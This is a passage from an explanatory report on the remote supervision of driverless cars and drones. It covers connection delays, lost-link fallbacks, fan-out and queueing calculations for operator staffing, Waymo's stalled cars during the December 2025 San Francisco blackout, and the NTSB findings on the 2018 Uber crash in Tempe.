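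Other road users are harder to predict because the software has no information about their intentions. Researchers have also trained models to generate the view the operator would see without the delay. According to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026), earlier work of this kind mostly concerned structured environments and did not test how accurate the predictions were over time in vehicle teleoperation. A generated image could show a cyclist riding straight ahead when the cyclist has already begun to turn. A display that clearly separates the predicted path from the real video therefore seems safer than one that replaces the video with generated images.

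### Why advice tolerates more delay

According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, five of the companies gave figures for one-way delay in their replies to the senator. Waymo reported about 150 ms for its operators in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 ms, with a worst case of 500 ms. Motional reported 300 ms from the car to the operator but only 80 ms back, presumably because video contains far more data than a reply. The delivery-robot and driverless-car company Nuro reported 200 ms, and Zoox reported a worst case of 333 ms. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, and Tesla's omission matters more because its operators can drive remotely.

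If the delay at Waymo's overseas centres is the same in both directions, the round trip takes about 500 ms. This would seriously handicap someone steering a car remotely in traffic, because it would delay every correction. In remote assistance, it delays only the human's answer, while the car steers and brakes using current data from its own sensors.

If a Waymo operator takes three seconds to answer, the answer reaches the car 3.5 seconds after the camera captured the scene when the operator is abroad, and 3.3 seconds after when the operator is in the United States. Moving the operator to the United States would save only 0.2 seconds. Average delay is therefore a weak argument against overseas assistance, although Markey's office is right that Waymo's overseas connections are slower. A longer route might also fail more often, but average delay does not measure that.

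Whether old advice is dangerous depends on how quickly the facts can change and whether the car can detect the change. "The left lane is closed" will probably still be true in ten seconds, but "You can go now" may not be. The advice to turn left that the Waymo car received at a red light was based on a yellow light, which lasts only a few seconds.

Delay is harder to handle when the operator is interpreting hand signals. If a car asks whether a police officer is waving it through, the officer may raise a palm to stop it while the answer is in transit. Software that could not interpret the first gesture may miss the second too. Zoox has promised that its taxis will ignore guidance that conflicts with reality, including outdated guidance, but a taxi must first detect the conflict. An expiry time on the answer helps if it is measured from when the camera captured the scene, not from when the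 operator responded.

### When the connection fails

A vehicle cannot immediately distinguish a long delay from a lost link. Messages are typically due at regular intervals, and if none arrives for a set period, the vehicle's software treats the link as lost and carries out an action that someone chose beforehand. If this period is too short, the vehicle reacts to brief interruptions. If it is too long, a remotely driven car keeps moving with nobody in control, covering about 14 metres each second at 50 km/h.

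| Vehicle | Preset action | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Continue the route | The route is clear and the gap in coverage is short | Another aircraft enters the route |
| Drone | Loiter (circle or hover) | The link is likely to return soon | The battery runs down while the drone stays out of range |
| Drone | Return to base | The drone has enough power and a clear way back | A headwind drains the battery, or a new crane stands in the way |
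| Drone | Land nearby | The ground below is open | People, traffic or water are below |
| Car | Continue | The automation can drive without help | The car meets a problem that only an operator can solve |
| Car | Pull over | There is a safe place at the roadside | Parked cars fill the kerb, or the car blocks an emergency exit |
| Car | Stop in its lane | The car cannot safely go any further | Traffic hits it from behind, or an ambulance cannot pass |

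A drone can combine these actions. It might loiter for a minute, return to base if the link stays down, and land early if its battery runs low. The plan also depends on other equipment. A radio jammer that breaks the link may also block satellite navigation, and a drone that cannot determine its position cannot reliably fly home.

A driverless car with working automation can usually continue without a link to its remote operator, because the link carries only advice. Several companies told Senator Markey that their cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition if they cannot reach an operator in time. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without the advice it requested.

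The problem is harder for a remotely driven car without such automation. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that ordinary driver assistance cannot take over, because lane-keeping systems need a driver to supervise them and emergency braking may only soften a collision. All that can be chosen is how hard to brake. The driver behind cannot see that the connection has failed and has no reason to expect a sudden stop.

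Brettin and colleagues simulated a vehicle losing its link and braking in front of another vehicle. They used about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of traffic on one urban street. Their two models of the following driver gave different collision rates, so the rates are shown here as ranges.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions with firm braking (3.4 m/s²) | Collisions with half that braking |
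|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |

These figures are not the probability of a crash each time a link fails, because the simulation left out cases with no vehicle behind and counted successive moments from the same recording as separate scenes. The two models' results also differ widely at longer reaction times. The comparison between firm and gentle braking is more informative, but it covers only rear-end collisions. Halving the deceleration doubles the stopping distance at 50 km/h from about 28 to 57 metres, which puts anyone in front at greater risk.

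Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to reduce the risk of hitting something ahead when the link fails. The operator's screen shows the path the car would follow if the link failed, and the operator must drive so that this path stays clear. The car can then stop more gently along it. But a long corridor may be impossible to keep clear on a busy street, and a pedestrian hidden behind a van can still step into it.

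### Many vehicles at once

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail for a fleet. If each of 1,000 cars loses its link 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, about one car is out of contact at any moment, and a road crew can deal with it. If the cars all depend on the same network, they could instead all lose contact at once, for a total of nearly nine hours a year.

Networks tend to fail when conditions on the ground are also unusual. *D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a trial in which remote train driving worked well on most runs until a music festival drew 17,500 people to a site beside the test area. The network became overloaded, and remote driving was impossible. After the San Francisco blackout, experts quoted in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) suspected that Waymo's stranded cars had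 lost their mobile connections, though Waymo did not confirm this.

Europe's Rail recommends reserving network capacity for remote operation, which would help when the network is congested, as at a festival, but not when the masts lose power. A second mobile provider helps only if its equipment uses a different power supply and cable. Dozens of drones returning to base together may likewise need the same airspace and landing pads while their batteries run down. Operating organisations can assign different heights and alternative landing sites before take-off, but must update them as conditions change, since a sports field chosen for emergency landings may be empty in the morning and full of children by the afternoon.

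## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

One operator can supervise several vehicles only because each vehicle can run without help part of the time. The fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can handle to an acceptable standard. For remote driving it is one, since a moving car needs steering almost continuously. For cars that only occasionally need an operator's guidance, it could be dozens, as long as they don't all need it at once.

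### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives fan-out (FO) from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to restore performance to that level.

Each robot repeats a cycle of one interaction followed by one period of neglect. Over a long shift it therefore uses a fraction IT ÷ (IT + NT) of the person's time. If the person moves from one robot to the next without a pause, the number of robots that fit into the shift is the inverse of that fraction:

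FO = (IT + NT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

If a drone flies by itself for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator could handle 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11 such drones. The added one is the drone the operator is attending to, which counts only if it keeps working during the interaction. A taxi that stands still until the operator responds would not count, so only ten of eleven such taxis would be moving at any moment.

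A high fan-out is not always good. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in a straight line until it meets an obstacle. Halving its speed roughly doubles its neglect time, so one person can handle more robots, but each robot gets less done. They therefore suggest also measuring the total work done as one person is given more robots. This total eventually stops rising, either because the person has no attention left or because the job has no use for another robot.

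Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first tried placing a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people left the robots alone in practice. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it only short tasks because they did not trust it with long ones.

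*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) uses this observation in a new model that separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the maximum fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. For example, if the operator of the 10-minute drones checks each one after three minutes, the fan-out is 3 ÷ 1 + 1 = 4 instead of 11. In the study's own test, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

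Interaction time also changes. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the instruction. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. The formula treats interaction time as fixed, so for large groups it overestimates how many robots one operator can supervise.

### Adding the time that vehicles wait

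The basic formula also assumes that a vehicle gets attention as soon as it needs it. Missy Cummings worked on this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology long before she criticised driverless taxis. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified three kinds of waiting. A vehicle waits while the operator works on its problem, which interaction time already includes. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, or wait unnoticed because the operator does not realise that it needs help. Adding the queueing and unnoticed time together as waiting time (WT) gives

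FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each of the 10-minute drones waits 20 seconds in a queue and 70 seconds unnoticed, the waiting time is 1.5 minutes. The fan-out is then 10 ÷ (1 + 1.5) + 1 = 5, less than half the original 11.

This formula counts the time a drone spends circling unnoticed as if it used the operator's time, so it does not measure how busy the operator is. Counting that time makes sense if the aim is to keep every vehicle working properly, because a waiting drone is not. A more practical problem is that waiting time depends on the number of vehicles. Queues would be longer with eleven drones than with four, so nobody can safely use waits measured with four to predict how a much larger group would perform. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

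### Experiments with several drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves, while the operators changed their routes when new threats or targets appeared and, in most conditions, armed and fired the weapons. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The participants were split into four groups of three. The first group saw the schedule as a text table, the second as a graphical timeline, and the third as a timeline with suggestions for avoiding busy periods. The fourth had software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

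Waits averaged 82 seconds while an operator worked on a problem, 35 seconds while a problem was in the queue and 264 seconds while a problem went unnoticed. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the calculated fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can supervise, by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with the other versions. The suggestions made supervision worse, because people who received them spent their spare moments trying to perfect the timetable and lost track of the drones.

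With only three people per version, the differences between versions are uncertain. Everyone also supervised four drones, so the reductions come from putting measured waiting times into the formula, not from observing performance decline as drones were added. The finding that more time was lost to unnoticed problems than to queues is more useful, because it suggests that having vehicles alert the operator to problems could help more than making the operator faster.

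*Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) describes a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper in which 12 people identified targets with one, two and four simulated drones. They either did the work manually, approved each of the software's actions, or let the software act unless they objected. With more drones, people dealt with a smaller share of events, and the decline was steepest under manual control. Enemy fire hit the drones significantly more often when a person had two than when they had one. The overall efficiency of the mission did not change significantly, so measuring efficiency alone would not have shown that more drones were harder to manage.

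In Ruff's study, requiring approval gave better results than letting the software act unless someone objected, but in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, software that acted unless someone objected had the smallest loss of capacity. The two studies measured different things, and Ruff's participants also had to catch the software's wrong suggestions, which is easier for someone who has to approve each one.

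Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that participants operating two drones could not effectively search the ground along the route, even with an autopilot that never failed, although the autopilot did help with the main mission. An autopilot removes the work of flying, but a person can still study only one video closely at a time. An operator inspecting power lines might therefore be able to supervise far fewer drones than one delivering parcels, even with identical aircraft.

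These experiments do not give one number for all vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person handled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. Bray-Miners and colleagues reviewed 53 works and found that additional vehicles generally increased workload but had inconsistent effects on performance. Most participants in these studies supervised a fixed group of vehicles, unlike driverless-taxi operators.

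### Why a shared pool is a queue

When driverless taxis share a pool of operators, each car requests help automatically, so operators don't have to notice the problem themselves. This should remove most of the time that vehicles spend waiting unnoticed, which Cummings and Mitchell measured, except when a car fails to detect that it needs help. The main remaining delay is the wait in the queue, which depends on how much work arrives and how many operators are on duty.

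Take an invented fleet of 2,000 active vehicles. Each sends one request every 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), and each answer takes an operator 20 seconds. The work arriving is

2,000 ÷ 1,800 × 20 ≈ 22

so it keeps about 22 operators busy on average. The fan-out formula gives almost the same result. With a neglect time of 1,800 seconds and an interaction time of 20, one operator could handle 91 vehicles, and 2,000 ÷ 91 is about 22.

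A company that employed exactly that many operators per shift would have long queues, because requests come in bunches. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to answer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 21 seconds with 23 operators, and more than 80% of cars would have to wait. With 30 operators, the average wait falls to 0.2 seconds and only 8% of cars wait. Answering this quickly means that some operators are idle at any moment, which also helps the operators. Studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, and staying below that level here takes 32 operators.

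These 32 operators are far more effective when they share the work. If each supervised a separate group of 62 or 63 cars, a car's operator would be busy roughly two times in three when it needed help, even if a colleague was free. If they shared all the cars, all 32 would be busy only about 3% of the times a car needed help.

But this advantage depends on the cars needing help at different times. If something affects the whole fleet and each car sends a request every 7.5 minutes instead of every 30, the work would require about 89 operators. A pool of 70, more than three times the number needed on an ordinary day, can answer only 210 of the 267 requests that arrive each minute, so the queue at first grows by 57 cars a minute.

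The queue does not grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Working at full speed, 70 operators answer 3.5 requests per second. The cars must also send 3.5 per second for the queue to stay level, and since each moving car sends one every 450 seconds, that takes

3.5 × 450 = 1,575 moving cars

The other 425 cars have stopped, 70 of them with an operator and 355 in the queue, where each waits about 100 seconds. A manager who tracked only the queue's length would see it level off, even though a fifth of the fleet was stopped on the streets.

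Small changes make the delays much worse. If the scenes are more confusing than usual and operators need 30 seconds per answer instead of 20, the same calculation gives 950 stopped cars, almost half the fleet, and an average wait of more than six minutes in the queue.

The calculation also leaves out how stopped cars affect each other. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that one stopped taxi can block another, so an operator may have to free particular cars before others can move. If five taxis are waiting in a narrow street, answering the fifth car first achieves nothing, but a system that treats every request separately might do that. Smith argues that poor methods of ranking and assigning requests can make delays grow faster than the shortage of operators alone would.

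### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends an operator a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that operators fell behind.

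The most detailed account of the company's side is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless taxis. Some traffic signals were dark from about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some cars back because its own depots had lost power. Around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park the cars or return them to their depots.

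The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. When the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., they had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. At 5:14 p.m. a dispatcher sent an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th Streets, but a stopped Waymo car held it up and it arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown. One crew got there in four minutes, but another found a Waymo car completely blocking Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who had phoned Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53 p.m.

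Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also had a queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. They had already struggled to get an effective response from Waymo on 8 June 2025, after five calls totalling 38 minutes.

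SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of these vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low because staff were busy handling the emergency. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service did not clear the streets because the cars still had to reach a depot or a parking space, often past more traffic lights that were out.

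#### How many cars stopped, and for how long

At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many of its cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It released some figures in its filing three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it.

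The 829 cars in the area made about two long stops each on average, though some probably made none and others several. Some accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 taxis stalled. Waymo warns that its total includes ordinary traffic jams and other stops unrelated to dark signals. The total also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, argued that much shorter stops can also cause long tailbacks when the lights are out.

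Waymo and SFMTA also disagree about how many cars first responders moved. A Waymo spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). SFMTA has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. Both counts are small, but each time a firefighter or police officer had to leave other work.

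Waymo has not published how many requests its cars made, how long its operators took to answer, or how long the cars stood still, so nobody outside the company can tell exactly why the operators fell behind. Lost mobile connections cannot be the whole explanation, because a surge in requests means many cars could still reach the operators.

A shortage of operators does not fully explain the delay either. Even if all 7,000 successful crossings had needed an answer, and each answer had taken 20 seconds as in the invented fleet, the work would have taken about 39 hours in total. A pool of 70 people could have done that in 33 minutes, and the crossings were spread over a much longer period. Waymo may have had fewer operators on duty that evening, or the operators may have needed far longer to judge a crowded junction. They also had to handle other requests from San Francisco and elsewhere. Some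 cars may have sent repeat requests because traffic had changed by the time the first answer arrived. In that case, the delay would have created extra work, as Smith feared.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo's most important change is that it can now mark a region as having a blackout. Its cars there can classify a dark signal as out of order with more confidence, so they send fewer confirmation requests. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, 55 minutes passed between the surge in these requests and the decision to suspend the service.

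Cutting requests is faster than adding operators. In the invented fleet, halving the surge would reduce the number of operators needed from 89 to about 44, well below the 70 available. Finding another 19 trained people on a Saturday evening could take longer than the blackout. But with fewer requests, more cars would cross dark junctions without a human check. The taxi workers' filing cites social media reports that some Waymo cars drove through dark junctions without stopping. Such reports are weak evidence, but they describe an error that could become more common if the cars' software wrongly rates a crossing as safe.

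At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun ranking problems by urgency. It would not say how many people it had added. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that the company analyses demand closely and can add operators to match it. Adding operators may work for a busy holiday, but on 20 December demand rose within an hour.

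Safety researcher Philip Koopman called the stalled cars an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, Fortune (2025) reported. That distinction is useful but incomplete, because the software decided when to ask for confirmation and what to do while waiting. The same backlog would have done much less harm if the cars had been able to pull over and wait at the kerb. Koopman also wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could block streets as well as knock out traffic signals, and cars would then need more help than a quick confirmation.

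### What a ratio of 43 to 1 means

In February 2026, Waymo reported 3,000 vehicles and roughly 70 operators on duty, or about 43 vehicles per operator. An operator may not be watching any vehicles between requests, so this ratio is not the number of vehicles each person watches at once.

The 3,000 vehicles include those parked, charging or under repair, and the 70 operators include the Event Response Team, which may spend much longer on each case. An average taken around the clock also does not show how many operators are working during the evening rush in one city.

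Waymo's other figures allow a rough correction for parked cars. The fleet's four million miles a week come to about 23,800 miles an hour. If a car averages 15 mph while driving, about 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each operator. The speed is a guess, but any plausible speed gives a ratio well below 43. The same figures give one hour of operator time for every 340 miles driven. This is a better measure for comparing companies or years, because adding parked cars does not change it.

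The number of operators on duty at any time is also smaller than the number employed. KQED reported that Waymo employs 70 operators. Keeping 70 desks staffed around the clock would take 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before counting holidays, illness and training.

The ratios in this field therefore describe quite different arrangements.

| Case | Vehicles per operator | What the number means |
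|---|---|---|
| Ruff's experiment | 1, 2 or 4 | Drones assigned to one person |
| Cummings and Mitchell's experiment | 4 | Drones assigned to one person |
| Invented fleet, operators always busy | 90 | The most the pool could handle if requests never came in bunches |
| Invented fleet, operators busy 70% of the time | 63 | Active cars for each person on duty |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | All cars, moving or not, for each person on duty |

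A higher ratio can mean that better software requests help less often, or that the company has cut staff and its cars wait longer for help. The number of requests and the waiting times are needed to tell which. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to state the ratio, according to SFCTA, although the company had two weeks earlier published both numbers needed to calculate it.

Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At 43 cars per operator, 20,000 cars would require about 470 operators on duty at once. Better software could considerably reduce the number needed on an ordinary day. But if the company cut staff accordingly, the software would help less in a disaster, because fewer operators would be available to answer the thousands of requests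 that a large fleet in one city can send within minutes.

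## Attention and situation awareness during monitoring

It is hard to keep paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. An operator who sees nothing go wrong for weeks gets no practice at handling problems and has little reason to expect them. Staffing calculations nevertheless assume that an operator who is free is also paying attention.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator's skills fade from lack of use, but when the operator has to step in, something unusual is probably happening that calls for more skill than the routine work did.

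### Why people stop noticing

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a long time and still notice rare but important events. People become less likely to notice such events the longer they watch, a decline known as the vigilance decrement (*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, 2026). Bainbridge cited earlier research suggesting that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) found that people monitoring the road from a simulated automated car also missed more hazards as the drive went on.

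There are two main explanations for why operators' attention declines during monitoring. One is that constant watching gradually exhausts attention because it is hard work, even though it looks easy. The other is that the work is too light, so the mind wanders. These explanations lead to opposite advice, since a second task should make matters worse for an overloaded operator but could help a bored one. An operator can also go from bored to overloaded in seconds, when a quiet hour ends with a hazard that needs an immediate response.

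Experience also affects where people look. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) lists four influences on a robot operator's gaze: how conspicuous something is, how likely an event is there, how much it matters, and how much effort it takes to look. Reliable automation makes events less likely, so an operator learns to look less often. This is reasonable after hundreds of uneventful trips, but it makes the operator less likely to be looking when the automation fails.

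*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) summarises a dispute among researchers over how far laboratory results apply to real work. Sceptics point out that people in monitoring jobs often get breaks from the task, and that laboratory displays may be unusually boring. Others reply that automation turns active operators into monitors however good the display is, which makes a decline in attention more likely. Military drone missions are often monotonous enough to raise the same concern, and so is some work on the road. In a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), 43.8% of driverless-taxi test operators said they felt bored and tired after an hour, though the survey does not show how many hazards they missed.

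### Watching, joining and taking over

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. For example, an operator might see a bus at the kerb with its doors open, understand that passengers are getting off, and anticipate that one of them will cross in front of the bus. An error at the first level usually leads to errors at the other two, but an operator can also see everything clearly and still misunderstand it.

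A driver maintains situation awareness almost without trying, because every steering correction shows how the car and the road are behaving. A person who only watches loses that feedback, and is often slower and less accurate when they have to step in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

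Remote operators may have to do three quite different jobs, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

| Job | What the operator knows at the start | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Watching continuously | How the situation developed, if they were paying attention | Missing a rare event |
| Joining an unfamiliar scene on request | Little beyond the question and the current pictures | Misunderstanding the scene |
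| Taking control at short notice | Depends on what they were doing before the alert | Acting before they understand |

Waymo's operators join scenes on request, so the vigilance decrement is a weak argument against this arrangement. Understanding the scene is still difficult, as an operator's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed. In a thesis on this task, Mutzenich (2022) argues that remote operators will inevitably have less situation awareness than a person in the vehicle, and examines how long they need to build it. The operator can take that time if the car is waiting somewhere safe.

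One person can have more than one of these jobs. Shi and colleagues call remote assistance reactive when it follows a request and proactive when an operator who is already monitoring decides to help. A company that expects proactive help depends on its operators' vigilance, even if they never control a vehicle directly.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeovers come from Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in set conditions but need a person in the driver's seat to take control when asked. That person has to notice the alert, understand the traffic, decide what to do, and then brake or steer until the car is under stable control.

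Takeover time usually means the time from the alert to the first movement of the controls. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) gives an average of 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A single figure is therefore a poor basis for design unless it comes from people doing similar things before a similar alert.

After an alert, the average driver begins to brake or steer several seconds before fully understanding the traffic. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people need 7 to 12 seconds after an alert to gain situation awareness, and up to 20 seconds to judge the relative speeds of surrounding vehicles. At 45 mph, a car travels about 140 to 240 metres in 7 to 12 seconds.

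A faster takeover is not necessarily a safer one. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that quick responses can come with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. In a driving experiment reported in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (2026), people responded faster to an emergency-style warning than to a calmer one for a planned takeover. An urgent warning helps when the driver only needs to brake, but it may help less when the driver first has to check whether the next lane is clear.

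### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to monitor it and take over in an emergency.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the collision from the car's data and video of the operator.

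| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards the phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and unknown object | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
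| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the operator steered | Turned the steering wheel |

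The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but no alert sounded when the pause began. If, when the pause ended, the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

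The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 mph to below 10 mph in the other three.

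#### What the operator was doing

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time, but the operator looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

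The NTSB blamed this crash on automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and so had many chances to learn that looking away usually had no consequences. Attention fading over time does not explain the crash well, because the show was already playing before the car left for public roads, and the operator's longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap, on the same stretch where the crash later happened. Investigators also ruled out fatigue.

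An earlier alarm might have helped. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, so braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have prevented the collision. The average takeover time of 2.7 seconds is just within that limit.

#### What Uber did not check

Uber's rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The company could have used the camera facing the operator to enforce them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

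Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that task to the driver, who used a tablet that made it simpler. The change allowed the company to run more test cars, but it removed someone who might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the phone. Uber's self-driving group had no safety department to assess that risk.

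Uber had therefore assigned an operator to cover for the software's weaknesses without making sure that the operator could do it. Its engineers suppressed braking because they assumed the operator would act, while its managers made attentive monitoring less likely. The operator was still responsible for putting the phone away. But Uber should have known that the rule was not working, since even occasional checks had found 18 violations in less than a year.

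When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, which is particularly valuable because the braking does not depend on anyone noticing the hazard.

An operator can pass an attention check without understanding the situation. Train drivers have long had to press a pedal or button regularly to show that they are awake, but *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* reports that they can learn to do this automatically while losing awareness of what is happening. An eye-tracking check is harder to pass by habit, but while it can show that an operator is facing the road, it can't show whether they have understood what is happening there.

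### From the driver's seat to the control room

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, criticises the assumption that remote operators can easily replace safety drivers in the vehicle. Some commercial plans would have one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles. The review argues that the remote task is fundamentally different, and that remote operators have poorer situation awareness, more mental work and less ability to intervene in time.

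A person in the car can turn to look in any direction, hear a siren and feel the car brake. A remote operator depends on cameras, perhaps with sound, and usually feels no movement. The connection also adds delay. In Tempe, an attentive driver would have had 1.9 seconds to begin braking after the car came out of a bend. The half-second delay that Provost and colleagues measured on commercial networks would have left a remote driver only 1.4 seconds. An operator monitoring 30 cars would also have needed to be watching that one at the time.

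Remote supervision helps with long periods of monitoring. An operator in a control room can hand a vehicle to a colleague and take a break, and a supervisor can see whether operators are using their phones. These advantages do little in an emergency that lasts two seconds.

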